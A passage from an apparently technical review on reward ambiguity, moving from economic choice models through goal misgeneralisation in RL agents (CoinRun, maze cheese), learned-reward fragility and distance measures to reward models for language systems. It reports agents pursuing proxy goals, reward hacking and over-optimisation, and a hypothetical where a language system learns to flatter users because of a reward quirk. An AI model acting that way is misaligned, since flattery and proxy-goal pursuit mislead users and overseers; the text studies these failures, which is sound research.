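
If we assume the firm gets nothing when it leaves, entering is less attractive, so the entry cost must be negative to explain why the firm enters so often. If we instead assume that staying has no fixed cost, the firm has more reason to stay, so the scrap value must be very large to explain why it leaves. Both models reproduce the firm's behaviour perfectly.

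Kalouptsidi and colleagues then used the true model and both estimated models to predict the effects of four policies. The table shows some of the resulting probabilities that the firm is active.

| Policy and situation | Before | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry subsidy of 0.9: enters when demand is low | 73.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry subsidy of 10%: enters when demand is low | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
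| Entry subsidy of 10%: stays when demand is medium | 80.9% | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |
| All demand levels equally likely next period: enters when demand is low | 73.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Entry cost copied from a cheaper market: enters when demand is low | 73.0% | 91.4% | 81.7% | 100.0% |

A subsidy of 0.9 adds a known amount, so all three models agree. A 10% subsidy is worth 0.9 in the true model, but in the estimated models it is 10% of an incorrect entry cost. With the scrap value set to zero, the firm appears to receive 0.5 for entering, so reducing the entry cost by 10% acts as a small tax and discourages entry. With the fixed cost set to zero, the subsidy is worth 11.35. The firm then enters and leaves repeatedly to collect it, and the firm's value rises about 16 times as much as in the true model.

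The new pattern of demand changes the transition law, which usually makes predictions unsafe, but the predictions here are correct because the potential u does not depend on demand. Its expected value in the next period depends only on whether the firm is active now, and the new pattern does not change that relationship. When Aguirregabiria and Suzuki changed how the firm's own status evolves in a similar model, the estimated model predicted changes in the wrong direction.

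In the last row, the cheaper market has a true entry cost of 6, so copying it is worth 3 to the firm. Setting both scrap values to zero reduces the estimated difference between the two entry costs to 1.1, and setting both fixed costs to zero increases it to 50.5. Applying the same rule to both markets does not make their estimated costs comparable, because each market's estimates contain a different u.

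### Farmland

The same problem arises with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied field owners' yearly choice of whether to plant crops, using land-use records from several hundred US counties between 2008 and 2013. Their model, which follows Scott (2013), includes crop returns and the number of years since the field last had crops. Choices change little from year to year. About 85% of fields with crops had crops again the next year, but only 1.6% of fields that had been without crops for two years were planted again.

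They estimated the model in two ways. The first sets the payoff of not planting to zero, apart from measured returns, however long the field has been without crops. The second uses the resale prices of fields. If the price of a field equals the value of owning it in its current condition, the prices provide the state values, which cannot be inferred from choices. Cao and colleagues' formula then gives the payoffs without arbitrarily setting the payoff of not planting to zero. The table shows average payoffs in dollars per acre.

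| Choice and condition of the field | Payoff of not planting set to 0 | Using land prices |
|---|---|---|
| Plant, after crops last year | −722 | −1,229 |
| Plant, after one year without crops | −2,584 | −1,119 |
| Plant, after two or more years without crops | −5,071 | −4,530 |
| Don't plant, after crops last year | 0 | −2,380 |
| Don't plant, after one year without crops | 0 | 470 |
| Don't plant, after two or more years without crops | 0 | −455 |

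Apart from rounding, the two columns differ by potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.95, so they explain the owners' choices equally well. But a statistical test based on the land prices rejected the assumption that not planting always has a payoff of zero. The first column also implies that a field is much more expensive to plant after a year's rest, which is implausible because rest usually restores the soil.

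In both versions, a permanent 10% rise in crop returns would increase the area of cropland by about 5.7% in the long run. The data identify how strongly owners respond to measured returns, so a change in those returns resembles a known addition to the payoffs.

They disagree about a tax on fertiliser. Owners who let a field rest need less fertiliser, so Kalouptsidi and colleagues represented the tax as an extra cost of replanting equal to 10% of what a year's rest saves. In the version based on land prices, resting saves an average of $110 per acre, and the tax reduces cropland by 16%. In the other version, resting appears to cost $1,862 per acre, so the tax turns into a subsidy of $186 and cropland grows by 32%. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the reported results match the version described here.)

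The test is good evidence against the payoff of zero, but the 16% fall is less certain. A tax averaging $11 per acre seems too small to cause such a large fall, which probably comes mostly from types of field where resting saves much more than average. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, at $804 to $2,700 for the cost of planting after crops and $284 to $4,020 after a year's rest. Finally, prices measure a field's value to a farmer only if buyers and owners are alike. If some buyers planned to build houses, the prices would reflect payoffs that the model leaves out.

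### Ranges instead of zeros

Even without land prices, an economist can avoid choosing an arbitrary zero. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues consider every set of payoffs that fits the data and satisfies a few mild restrictions, then calculate the highest and lowest outcomes those payoffs allow. They tested the method in simulations and on firms' decisions to export.

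Mild restrictions can be enough, as the simulated firm shows. If the economist knows only that the entry cost is not negative and the scrap value is at most 20, then u lies between −10 and 9.47. The entry cost therefore lies between 0 and 18.5, and a 10% subsidy is worth between 0 and 1.85. This range contains the true value of 0.9 and excludes both the tax of 0.05 and the subsidy of 11.35 that the two zeros produced.

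With limited data, the ends of such a range are themselves uncertain. *Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing* (2026) addresses this problem, and one of its examples is the value of a firm under a new policy. For some policies, this value is a fixed number plus a weighted sum of the unknown payoffs, so an economist can find its highest and lowest possible values by linear programming, which optimises weighted sums under constraints.

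All these predictions also depend on the assumed distribution of the shocks. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that economists use this assumption twice, first to estimate the payoffs and then to solve the model for the new policy. The assumption matters particularly when a policy adds an action. In the two-lever world, the expert goes to room A with probability 0.711. Adding a second handle to lever L raises this to 0.831, because the model gives the new handle its own independent shock, so lever L has another chance to be the most attractive option. A person who cares only about the rooms would go to room A as often as before.

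## Trained agents and rewards that failed in a changed setting

The economists in the previous section could work out exactly which payoffs their data did not determine. The same ambiguity arises with large neural networks, but there nobody can work it out exactly. Between 2020 and 2023, several research groups found trained agents and learned rewards that did well in training and failed when the setting changed. Some groups also looked for ways to predict such failures without training a policy.

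### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to test whether agents can cope with unseen levels. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond obstacles that kill on contact. Only the coin gives a reward. A program generates the levels, so there are practically unlimited levels available.

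Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels. Because the coin always lay at the end, reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in every level. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a changed environment but appears to pursue something other than the training reward.

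A raw success rate can hide the failure. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still collected the coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%, because a character that crosses the whole level runs into many coins by accident. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at staying alive.

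Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. When 2% of levels have a random coin, an agent that ignores coins but picks up about 55% of them by accident loses less than 1% of the available reward. Even this small loss was apparently enough for training to favour the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found another remedy. If the coin could lie anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. Both changes separated the coin from the end of the level, as swapping the wires separated the room reward from the lever reward.

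Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze game, always placing the cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, and made this region larger step by step. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an unreliable sign of cheese.

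When training does not distinguish between two goals, the network's inductive bias determines which one the agent pursues. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward is consistent with pursuing either colour or shape, so it cannot be used to tell which choice was right.

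An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the reward. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

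### A correct reward and a wrong policy

In these failures the error was in the policy, whereas in the earlier inverse reinforcement learning cases it was in the learned reward. In CoinRun, the designers wrote the reward, which gave 10 for the coin wherever the coin lay, so it was still correct in the new levels. The policy failed because training had never included a level in which running to the end was the wrong thing to do.

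The CoinRun agent scores badly on its training reward in the new levels, so anyone who can still compute that reward there will notice the problem, and further training with it should help. But a policy that maximises an incorrect learned reward scores well on that reward, which hides the problem, and further training only makes the policy better at the wrong task.

The ambiguity nevertheless has the same cause. Langosco and colleagues relate it to Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability, since the two goals differ only in levels that the agent never saw in training. The rules of the game did not change either, so the new levels are best understood as new starting points that lead to states absent from the training data.

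Finding out what a trained agent is pursuing requires inferring a reward from its behaviour. In the original levels, an agent would act the same way whether its goal was to keep moving right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these goals by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so moving right was the better description of its goal.

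The agent also had a critic, a network that estimates future reward and guides the policy during training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. So the policy and the critic generalised differently, and a researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

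Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a policy's path to tell whether it is pursuing the wrong goal or no longer pursuing any goal. The first treats the policy as an agent seeking a goal and averages the path's probability over many possible goals. The second treats it as a device that follows a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes, and averages over many possible rules. A policy counts as misgeneralising if its reward in the new setting is low and its path is more probable under the first explanation. On a small grid, a path to the old goal position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, and it is hard to say which goals to include.

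### Training a new policy on a finished reward

A learned reward can fail even if the environment stays exactly the same. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied rewards learned from comparisons, using a procedure that repeats four steps:

1. A policy called the sampler acts in the environment and produces short clips of behaviour.
2. A judge compares pairs of clips. Here the judge was a program that knew the true reward and made random errors, following the formula for noisy comparisons from an earlier section.
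3. A neural network adjusts its reward to fit the judge's choices.
4. The sampler trains on the new reward.

Researchers usually test a learned reward by how well the sampler, the policy trained alongside it, performs. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the reward and used it to train a new policy, the relearner, from scratch. If the reward accurately describes the task, the relearner should do about as well as the sampler.

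On the half-cheetah, a simulated runner, the researchers varied how long the sampler trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps, with the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Longer training made the samplers better and the relearners worse. The researchers set no threshold for failure, so this is a trend in average true reward, not a failure rate.

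They suggest the cause is the mixture of clips. Once the agent had practised for a long time, nearly all the clips showed skilled running, so the judge rarely compared clumsy behaviour with slightly less clumsy behaviour. An agent relearning the task starts out clumsy and needs guidance from those comparisons. AIRL has a similar weakness, which Fu and colleagues reduced by keeping samples from earlier rounds.

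The other main test used a 20 × 20 grid divided into an inside and an outside half, with a narrow gap between them and a reward for staying inside. When the reward came from a single neural network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about equally well either way, so testing them alone would not have shown the difference.

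Samplers seldom went outside, so the comparisons put few limits on the reward there, and the networks mistakenly gave some outside squares high rewards. A planner favours the squares with the most overestimated rewards. If the errors on 200 outside squares are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the largest will typically be about 2.7. Averaging five independent networks reduces it to about 1.2, which is less likely to exceed the reward for staying inside. Weak optimisation cannot explain the failures on this grid, because the researchers computed the relearners' policies directly from the learned reward.

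On a smaller grid with a single rewarding corner, however, relearners did slightly better than their samplers and did not get significantly worse with longer practice. McKinney and colleagues caution that their true rewards were simple and that remedies such as averaging networks may not work on larger tasks.

A follow-up, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), repeated the retraining test on flawed reward functions after correcting them with its method. New policies did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the repair. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as in the repair. This is sensible advice, but a reward function that works only if training stops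 in time still scores some wrong behaviour too highly.

### Comparing rewards directly

Retraining an agent to test a learned reward is slow, and a poor result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. A flawed reward can also produce a good policy. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a learned reward for a small grid gave distorted values after the researchers added a second goal block, but the resulting policy was still good. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how such a reward can fail later. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B.

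They therefore proposed a distance between two rewards that requires no policy, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. Its first step removes potential shaping by converting each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γm

Here M(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, over randomly drawn actions and next states, and m is the average of M over all states. If someone shapes the reward by giving state s a potential of 1, every reward for leaving s falls by 1, but so does M(s), and the two changes cancel. The term γM(s′) cancels the potential of the next state in the same way, and γm removes the remaining constant.

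The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling a reward does not change the distance.

Under the room reward in the two-lever world, M is 1 for room A and 0 elsewhere, so m is 0.25. The standard form is 0.9 − 0.225 = 0.675 for any move into room A and −0.225 for every other move. This is the entry reward from the first section minus a constant, so the distance between the room reward and the entry reward is 0. The lever reward has a different standard form, and its distance from the room reward is 0.78 if every conceivable transition counts equally.

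Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from using the wrong reward under any transition law. If an agent maximises R₂ when the true reward is R₁, its loss is at most

16K ‖R₁‖ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the distance, ‖R₁‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K is the largest factor by which an optimal policy might use some transition more often than the coverage distribution does. The discount factor has to stay the same. The limit is also very loose. In the two-lever world, the factor multiplying D is more than 2,500, while the agent can lose at most 0.9, so the bound says nothing until the distance falls below about 0.0004.

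### The maze with the moved wall

To test whether the distance predicts failure in practice, Gleave and colleagues used the maze in which Fu and colleagues had tested AIRL. They learned several rewards with the wall in its original position and measured their distance from the true reward there. They then trained new policies on these rewards with the wall in each position. The table shows the average true score over nine runs, where higher is better. "Regression" is a network trained directly on true reward values, and "mirage" is a reward designed to make the distance misleading.

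| Reward | EPIC distance, random moves | EPIC distance, random and expert moves | Score, original wall | Score, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
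| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The learned rewards with distances below 0.1 worked in both mazes, and those with distances above 0.4 failed in both. No learned reward had a distance between 0.1 and 0.4, so the test shows only that the distance separates very good rewards from very bad ones. The distance did not predict how the two good rewards ranked in the new maze.

Both AIRL rewards failed even with the wall in its original place, although the policies trained alongside them had scored −5.43 and −5.05. Someone who checked only those policies would have thought the rewards were fine. The state-only result also contradicts that of Fu and colleagues and adds to the evidence that AIRL's success depends on training details.

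The mirage reward is identical to the true one except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random moves rarely reach this spot, so the distance measured on them was the smallest in the table except for the true reward's. A mixture of random and expert moves reaches the spot more often and exposed the problem. Any method that tests a reward only by its outputs, including retraining, has the same weakness.

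### Measures for one transition law

EPIC's first step averages over next states whether or not the environment allows them. This is an advantage for a hand-written reward, because an impossible transition may become possible later, but for a learned reward it means evaluating a neural network on transitions unlike any in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, to which a learned reward could assign any value.

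Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps the two steps but draws next states from a model of the environment's transitions. In one test, they replaced a good reward's values on impossible transitions with random noise. Policies trained on the altered reward did as well as before. Its distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD.

In a simulated robot arm task, a reward learned by regression led to an average score of 82.3, and one learned from comparisons led to 32.8. EPIC put the worse reward slightly closer to the true one (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD put it slightly further away (0.064 against 0.050). DARD therefore ranked the two correctly, but the gap between its distances was small for such a large difference in score. In another task, steering among bouncing balls, a reward with a DARD distance of 0.110 led to a score of 10.8, compared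 with 9.6 for the true reward. DARD distances can help to rank rewards within one task, but the same distance may occur with success in one task and failure in another.

DARD is suitable only if the transition dynamics will not change much after the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, as in the maze above, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison.

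Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that DARD has no proven limit on the loss and can still depend on rewards for impossible transitions. Their own family of measures, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), removes redistribution over next states as well as potential shaping. One way to do this is to choose any policy π, such as acting at random, and compute

c(s, a) = Σ T(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

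where V is the value of each state under π. The result is the advantage of each action over what π would earn on average. The next steps divide this list of numbers by its overall size and measure the distance between the lists for the two rewards.

Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the learned one. Suppose an agent switches from one policy to another that R₂ ranks at least as high, and consider the largest amount of R₁ that it could lose by doing so. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every STARC measure d there are positive constants L and U such that

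L × d × range ≤ largest loss ≤ U × d × range

The range is the difference in R₁ between the best and worst policies. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small loss relative to this range. Any other measure with this property differs from STARC only by bounded factors.

The researchers compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. In the robot arm task, they had to estimate the STARC distance from samples, and the estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90 instead of 0. The other rewards were further away, in the expected order, so the estimates were useful for ranking rewards but not as absolute distances.

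### One environment or every environment

The two-lever world shows the limitations of each measure. The table compares the room reward with the lever reward. The STARC distance is halved so that its maximum is 1. The last column shows how much the machine from the first section loses by maximising the lever reward when the room reward is the true one.

| Wiring | EPIC | DARD | STARC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
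| Original | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped | 0.78 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

DARD and STARC match the loss perfectly in each environment, but a designer who computed them only for the original wiring would have had no warning of what happens after the swap. EPIC can show the risk before the swap, but its distance is large even where the lever reward is harmless.

A distance that stays the same in every environment must be too pessimistic in some of them. Gleave and colleagues note that if the next state is random whatever the agent does, and the reward does not depend on the action, all policies earn the same, so a wrong reward does no harm. McKinney and colleagues saw this pessimism on their smaller grid, where the EPIC distance of the learned rewards grew with longer practice while the relearners did as well as before.

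Skalse and colleagues do not consider the dependence on one environment a serious limitation, because a designer can use the transition law of the environment where the reward will be used and needs only samples from it. This is reasonable when the designer knows the target environment and can collect data there. Otherwise a measure like EPIC is safer, provided its coverage distribution includes the transitions that will matter. Coverage is still an active problem, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies comparisons where only a few of the possible transitions are available.

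All of these measures need the true reward, or something close to it, for comparison. Benchmarks provide it, but most real tasks do not. Gleave and colleagues suggest spending money once on a careful approximation built from a large set of human judgements. If the approximation's EPIC distance from the true reward is at most ε, then a learned reward's distance from the true reward exceeds its distance from the approximation by at most ε. Nobody can measure ε directly without the true reward. They also suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, since several that agree are more likely to be right. But rewards learned from the same environment can share an error. For example, any method that favours immediate rewards would learn the lever reward.

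## Reward models for language systems outside their training data

A reward model for a language system is a neural network that reads a request and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it on people's choices between answers, then use its scores to train the language system. They often rely on those scores for topics, languages and tasks that the choices did not cover.

### From comparisons to a trained system

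*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as two steps. In the first, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model r learns to predict their choices. It uses the earlier section's formula for a judge who sometimes errs, here called the Bradley–Terry formula, which sets the log odds that people choose one answer over another equal to the difference between the answers' scores.

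In the second step, a reinforcement learning method adjusts the language system, which is the policy π, to maximise

average of r(x, y) − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting system, π_ref, and λ sets the price of moving. For each prompt, the best policy gives an answer a probability proportional to

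π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ)

An entropy-regularised expert making a single choice follows the same rule, except that it starts from a uniform distribution over actions instead of an older system's distribution.

Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that it ranks as people did. Random guessing scores 50%. Once training ends, the language system runs without the reward model. Even if the reward model was right, the system can also fail in new situations because of what its policy learned, as the CoinRun agent did.

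### Which parts of the theory carry over

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, treat a single answer as a one-step decision problem in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. They argue that longer dynamics often don't matter for this kind of task. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, instead treat each token (a word or part of a word) as an action that extends the text. In both versions the transition law is the same wherever the system is used, because the chosen token is always added to the text.

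Most of the ambiguity from earlier sections then disappears. There are no random next states, so redistribution cannot occur. Shaping can only add the same number to the scores of all complete answers to a prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes the zero level of a reward model as arbitrary for each prompt. The added number doesn't change people's choices or the best policy, because a system that answers one prompt doesn't choose the prompt. A stronger language system gives the same possible answers different probabilities. A reward model would therefore work for any language system if it were trained on unlimited comparisons of every possible answer, made by people whose standards stayed the same.

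The arbitrary numbers start to matter when an answer influences the next prompt. Suppose a developer trains a system on its total score over two turns of a conversation, and the reward model happens to add 3 to every reply that follows a message of thanks. An honest first answer scores 1 and leads to a complaint, and the best reply to the complaint scores 1, for a total of 2. A flattering first answer scores 0 and leads to thanks, and the best reply scores 1 + 3 = 4, for a total of 4. The system learns to flatter, although no human choice supported the extra 3. The cause is the same as for the delivery driver who gains some control over the weather. This example is an inference from the theory, and the sources on reward models do not report such a failure.

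An agent that uses software depends even more on its surroundings. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for computer-using agents, defines a run as a request followed by alternating screenshots and actions, so the software determines part of every run. An update that changes what a button does changes the transition law, and a new tool enlarges the action set. Other users who edit the same files also affect what happens next.

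The results on added actions imply that comparisons made without a tool cannot determine the reward for using it. Applying those results to language agents is again an inference. Reward models also differ from the tables of rewards in the theorems because they read descriptions of tools and build on networks already trained on a great deal of text. This may let them score an unfamiliar tool sensibly, but the comparisons don't guarantee it.

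### Low average error and a large loss

A reward model can also fail without any change in the environment, because training a policy on its scores changes which answers it scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in an early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller ones on its choices, and optimised answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its language models are several generations old.

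*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) explains mathematically why a reward model with low error on its training data can still produce a policy that performs badly. It compares the model's average error over its data distribution with the loss of a policy optimised against the model. In a given environment, if the data cover every state and action, a sufficiently small error guarantees a small loss. But for any fixed level of error, however small, some realistic data distributions still allow a large loss.

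The guarantee depends on coverage. If every possible answer makes up at least a share d of the data and the average error is ε, no single score can be wrong by more than ε/d, and choosing the answer with the highest score loses at most 2ε/d. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens, so d is at most about 10⁻⁹⁴ and the guarantee is useless in practice.

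A reward model with a small average error on its training data can still give its highest score to a bad answer. Suppose a prompt has more than 100 different bad answers, so at least one of them makes up less than 1% of the data. If a reward model scores that answer slightly above the best one and is correct everywhere else, its average error is below about 1% of the range of rewards, but a policy that maximises the score gives the bad answer every time. With more bad answers, the error can be even smaller. The argument requires only a bad policy whose behaviour is rare in the data, so the failure can occur even if the environment doesn't change.

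Fluri and co-authors show that similar problems persist when training penalises departures from the starting system, as RLHF does. The formula for the best policy shows when the penalty, weighted by λ, helps. Suppose the starting system gives a certain bad answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 2 points higher than every other answer. With λ = 0.2, the trained system gives this answer with probability 0.02. With λ = 0.1, the probability is 0.998. The answer's score adds only about 0.000002 to the average error on the starting system's answers, so a test on them would almost certainly miss it. A larger λ makes the bad answer less likely, but it suppresses rare excellent answers in the same way.

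### Three causes of failure

When a reward model does badly on new data, the cause may be ambiguity, error outside the training data, or a change in people's judgements, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Effect of more data of the same kind | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comparisons leave the reward ambiguous | Nobody compared runs that used a new tool | None | Comparisons of runs with the tool |
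| The model makes errors where it has little data | It overrates a rare answer | Slow improvement | Comparisons of the answers that the current system gives |
| People's judgements depend on the context | They want short answers in a chat and long ones in a report | More confidence in the mixture | Including the context in the prompt |

When judgements depend on a context that the prompt doesn't mention, no single reward fits them all. Suppose 70% of comparisons come from people writing reports, who choose the longer of two answers 90% of the time. The rest come from people chatting, who choose it 20% of the time. Overall, people choose the longer answer 69% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.8 higher. This score predicts the average choice perfectly, but it makes the model favour longer answers in chats too. The missing context resembles the chime in an earlier section, which affected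 a person's reward but did not appear in the state.

### New datasets and new domains

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one set of preferences and tested them, without further training, on other sets of the same broad kind. The table shows the percentage accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three helpfulness datasets.

| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
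|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

On every test dataset, the reward model trained on that same dataset did best. The largest gap was 11.7 points, for the model trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The average gap was 5.22 points across two families of language model, including three datasets about harmlessness. All the models in the table still did clearly better than chance.

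Le and colleagues mainly studied whether a small model's judgements could replace the original labels. Training a large model on these judgements widened the average gap by only 1.15 points, and penalising changes to the large model's internal representations reduced that increase to 0.23 points. The change of dataset therefore hurt performance more than the poorer labels did. The penalty did not help everywhere, as one model trained on HelpSteer3 still did worse on Anthropic Helpful than the small model that had supplied its labels.

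The cause of the 5.22-point gap is unclear, because the datasets differ in several ways. Anthropic Helpful records people's choices between two answers, and the preferred answers average 56 tokens. HelpSteer3 uses graded judgements from several people, and the preferred answers average 389 tokens. UltraFeedback uses ratings by GPT-4. If the judges had different standards, even a perfect model of one group's judgements would not always match another's. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these effects. Having one group of people judge answers from all the datasets would show how much of the gap comes from the judges.

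Results for new subject areas are mixed. *RM-OPD* (2026) used three specialist domains to train a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it judges. On ordinary chat, which was not one of them, the training raised accuracy from 59.43% to 60.98%. A competing model trained on a mixture of domains scored 58.14% on chat, below that starting point, but it did better on one test of creative writing, with 67.72% against 64.96% for the RM-OPD model.

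*OpenReward* (2025) reports a clearer success with long answers that require knowledge. Its reward model looks up evidence before judging an answer. Although trained on only 27,000 examples, it substantially outperformed two earlier reasoning models on benchmarks outside its training domains. Looking up evidence probably helps transfer because the model can check an unfamiliar claim without relying on similar answers from its training data.

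*MemReward* (2026) trained language models on predicted rewards. Its predictor links each new question to similar earlier ones and infers from them whether an answer deserves a reward. The researchers trained it on ten benchmarks, then applied it to three other sets of questions, on mathematics, social situations and physical common sense. A 3-billion-parameter language model trained on the predictions scored 0.23 points below one trained with true labels. The gap was 0.75 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while scores varied by about 2 points between runs. The result suggests that a reward predictor can transfer almost without loss to new questions that have correct answers, but it is weak evidence about matters of taste.

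### Answers from a different system

A reward model usually learns from one system's answers and then has to score another's, or the same system's after further training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% on familiar kinds of prompts and answers to 65.69% when researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones. The test is crude because trained systems rarely produce random words, but it shows how much the scores depend on the form of the answers.

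The survey also covers implicit reward models. Developers can train a system directly on comparisons, with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and then work backwards from the formula for the best policy to the reward:

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a number for each prompt

These implicit models transfer less well than separately trained ones, and lose up to 7% in accuracy on answers from a different system.

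A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark may not predict how well it trains a policy. Razin and colleagues point out that a benchmark's answers can differ substantially from those the policy gives during training. They also prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if its scores vary little across the answers the policy is likely to give. The time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to the variance of those scores raised to the power −1/3.

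Suppose a weak system's answers usually score −1, 0 or 1, and a stronger system's usually score 0.98, 0.99 or 1. The same reward model ranks both sets correctly, but the variance of the scores is 10,000 times smaller for the stronger system, which makes the lower limit on its training time about 22 times higher if nothing else differs. A reward model that suits one system can therefore train another poorly without making any mistakes. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a learned reward with a higher variance could train a system better than the true reward.

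### New languages

A reward model trained in English can transfer to other languages, but the benefit varies. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) used readers' preferences from three Reddit forums and translated the test examples into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Models trained on the English preferences had accuracies between 0.57 and 0.68, compared with 0.51 to 0.60 for the language model before this training. Training made no difference on science questions in Korean, but it raised accuracy from 0.51 to 0.68 on simple explanations in Chinese. Machine translation may have obscured some differences readers had noticed between answers.

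*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that an English implicit reward model had a higher average accuracy across the tested languages than a reward model trained on real multilingual preferences. Translating the answers into English before scoring them made the scores unreliable. The test used only 100 answer pairs for each language, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. Accuracy therefore measures agreement with GPT-4o, not with speakers of those languages.

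Newer reward models also do better outside English than older ones. *CroCo* (2026) tested two on a benchmark translated into 23 other languages, and both outperformed the benchmark's original baselines.

### Tools and long tasks

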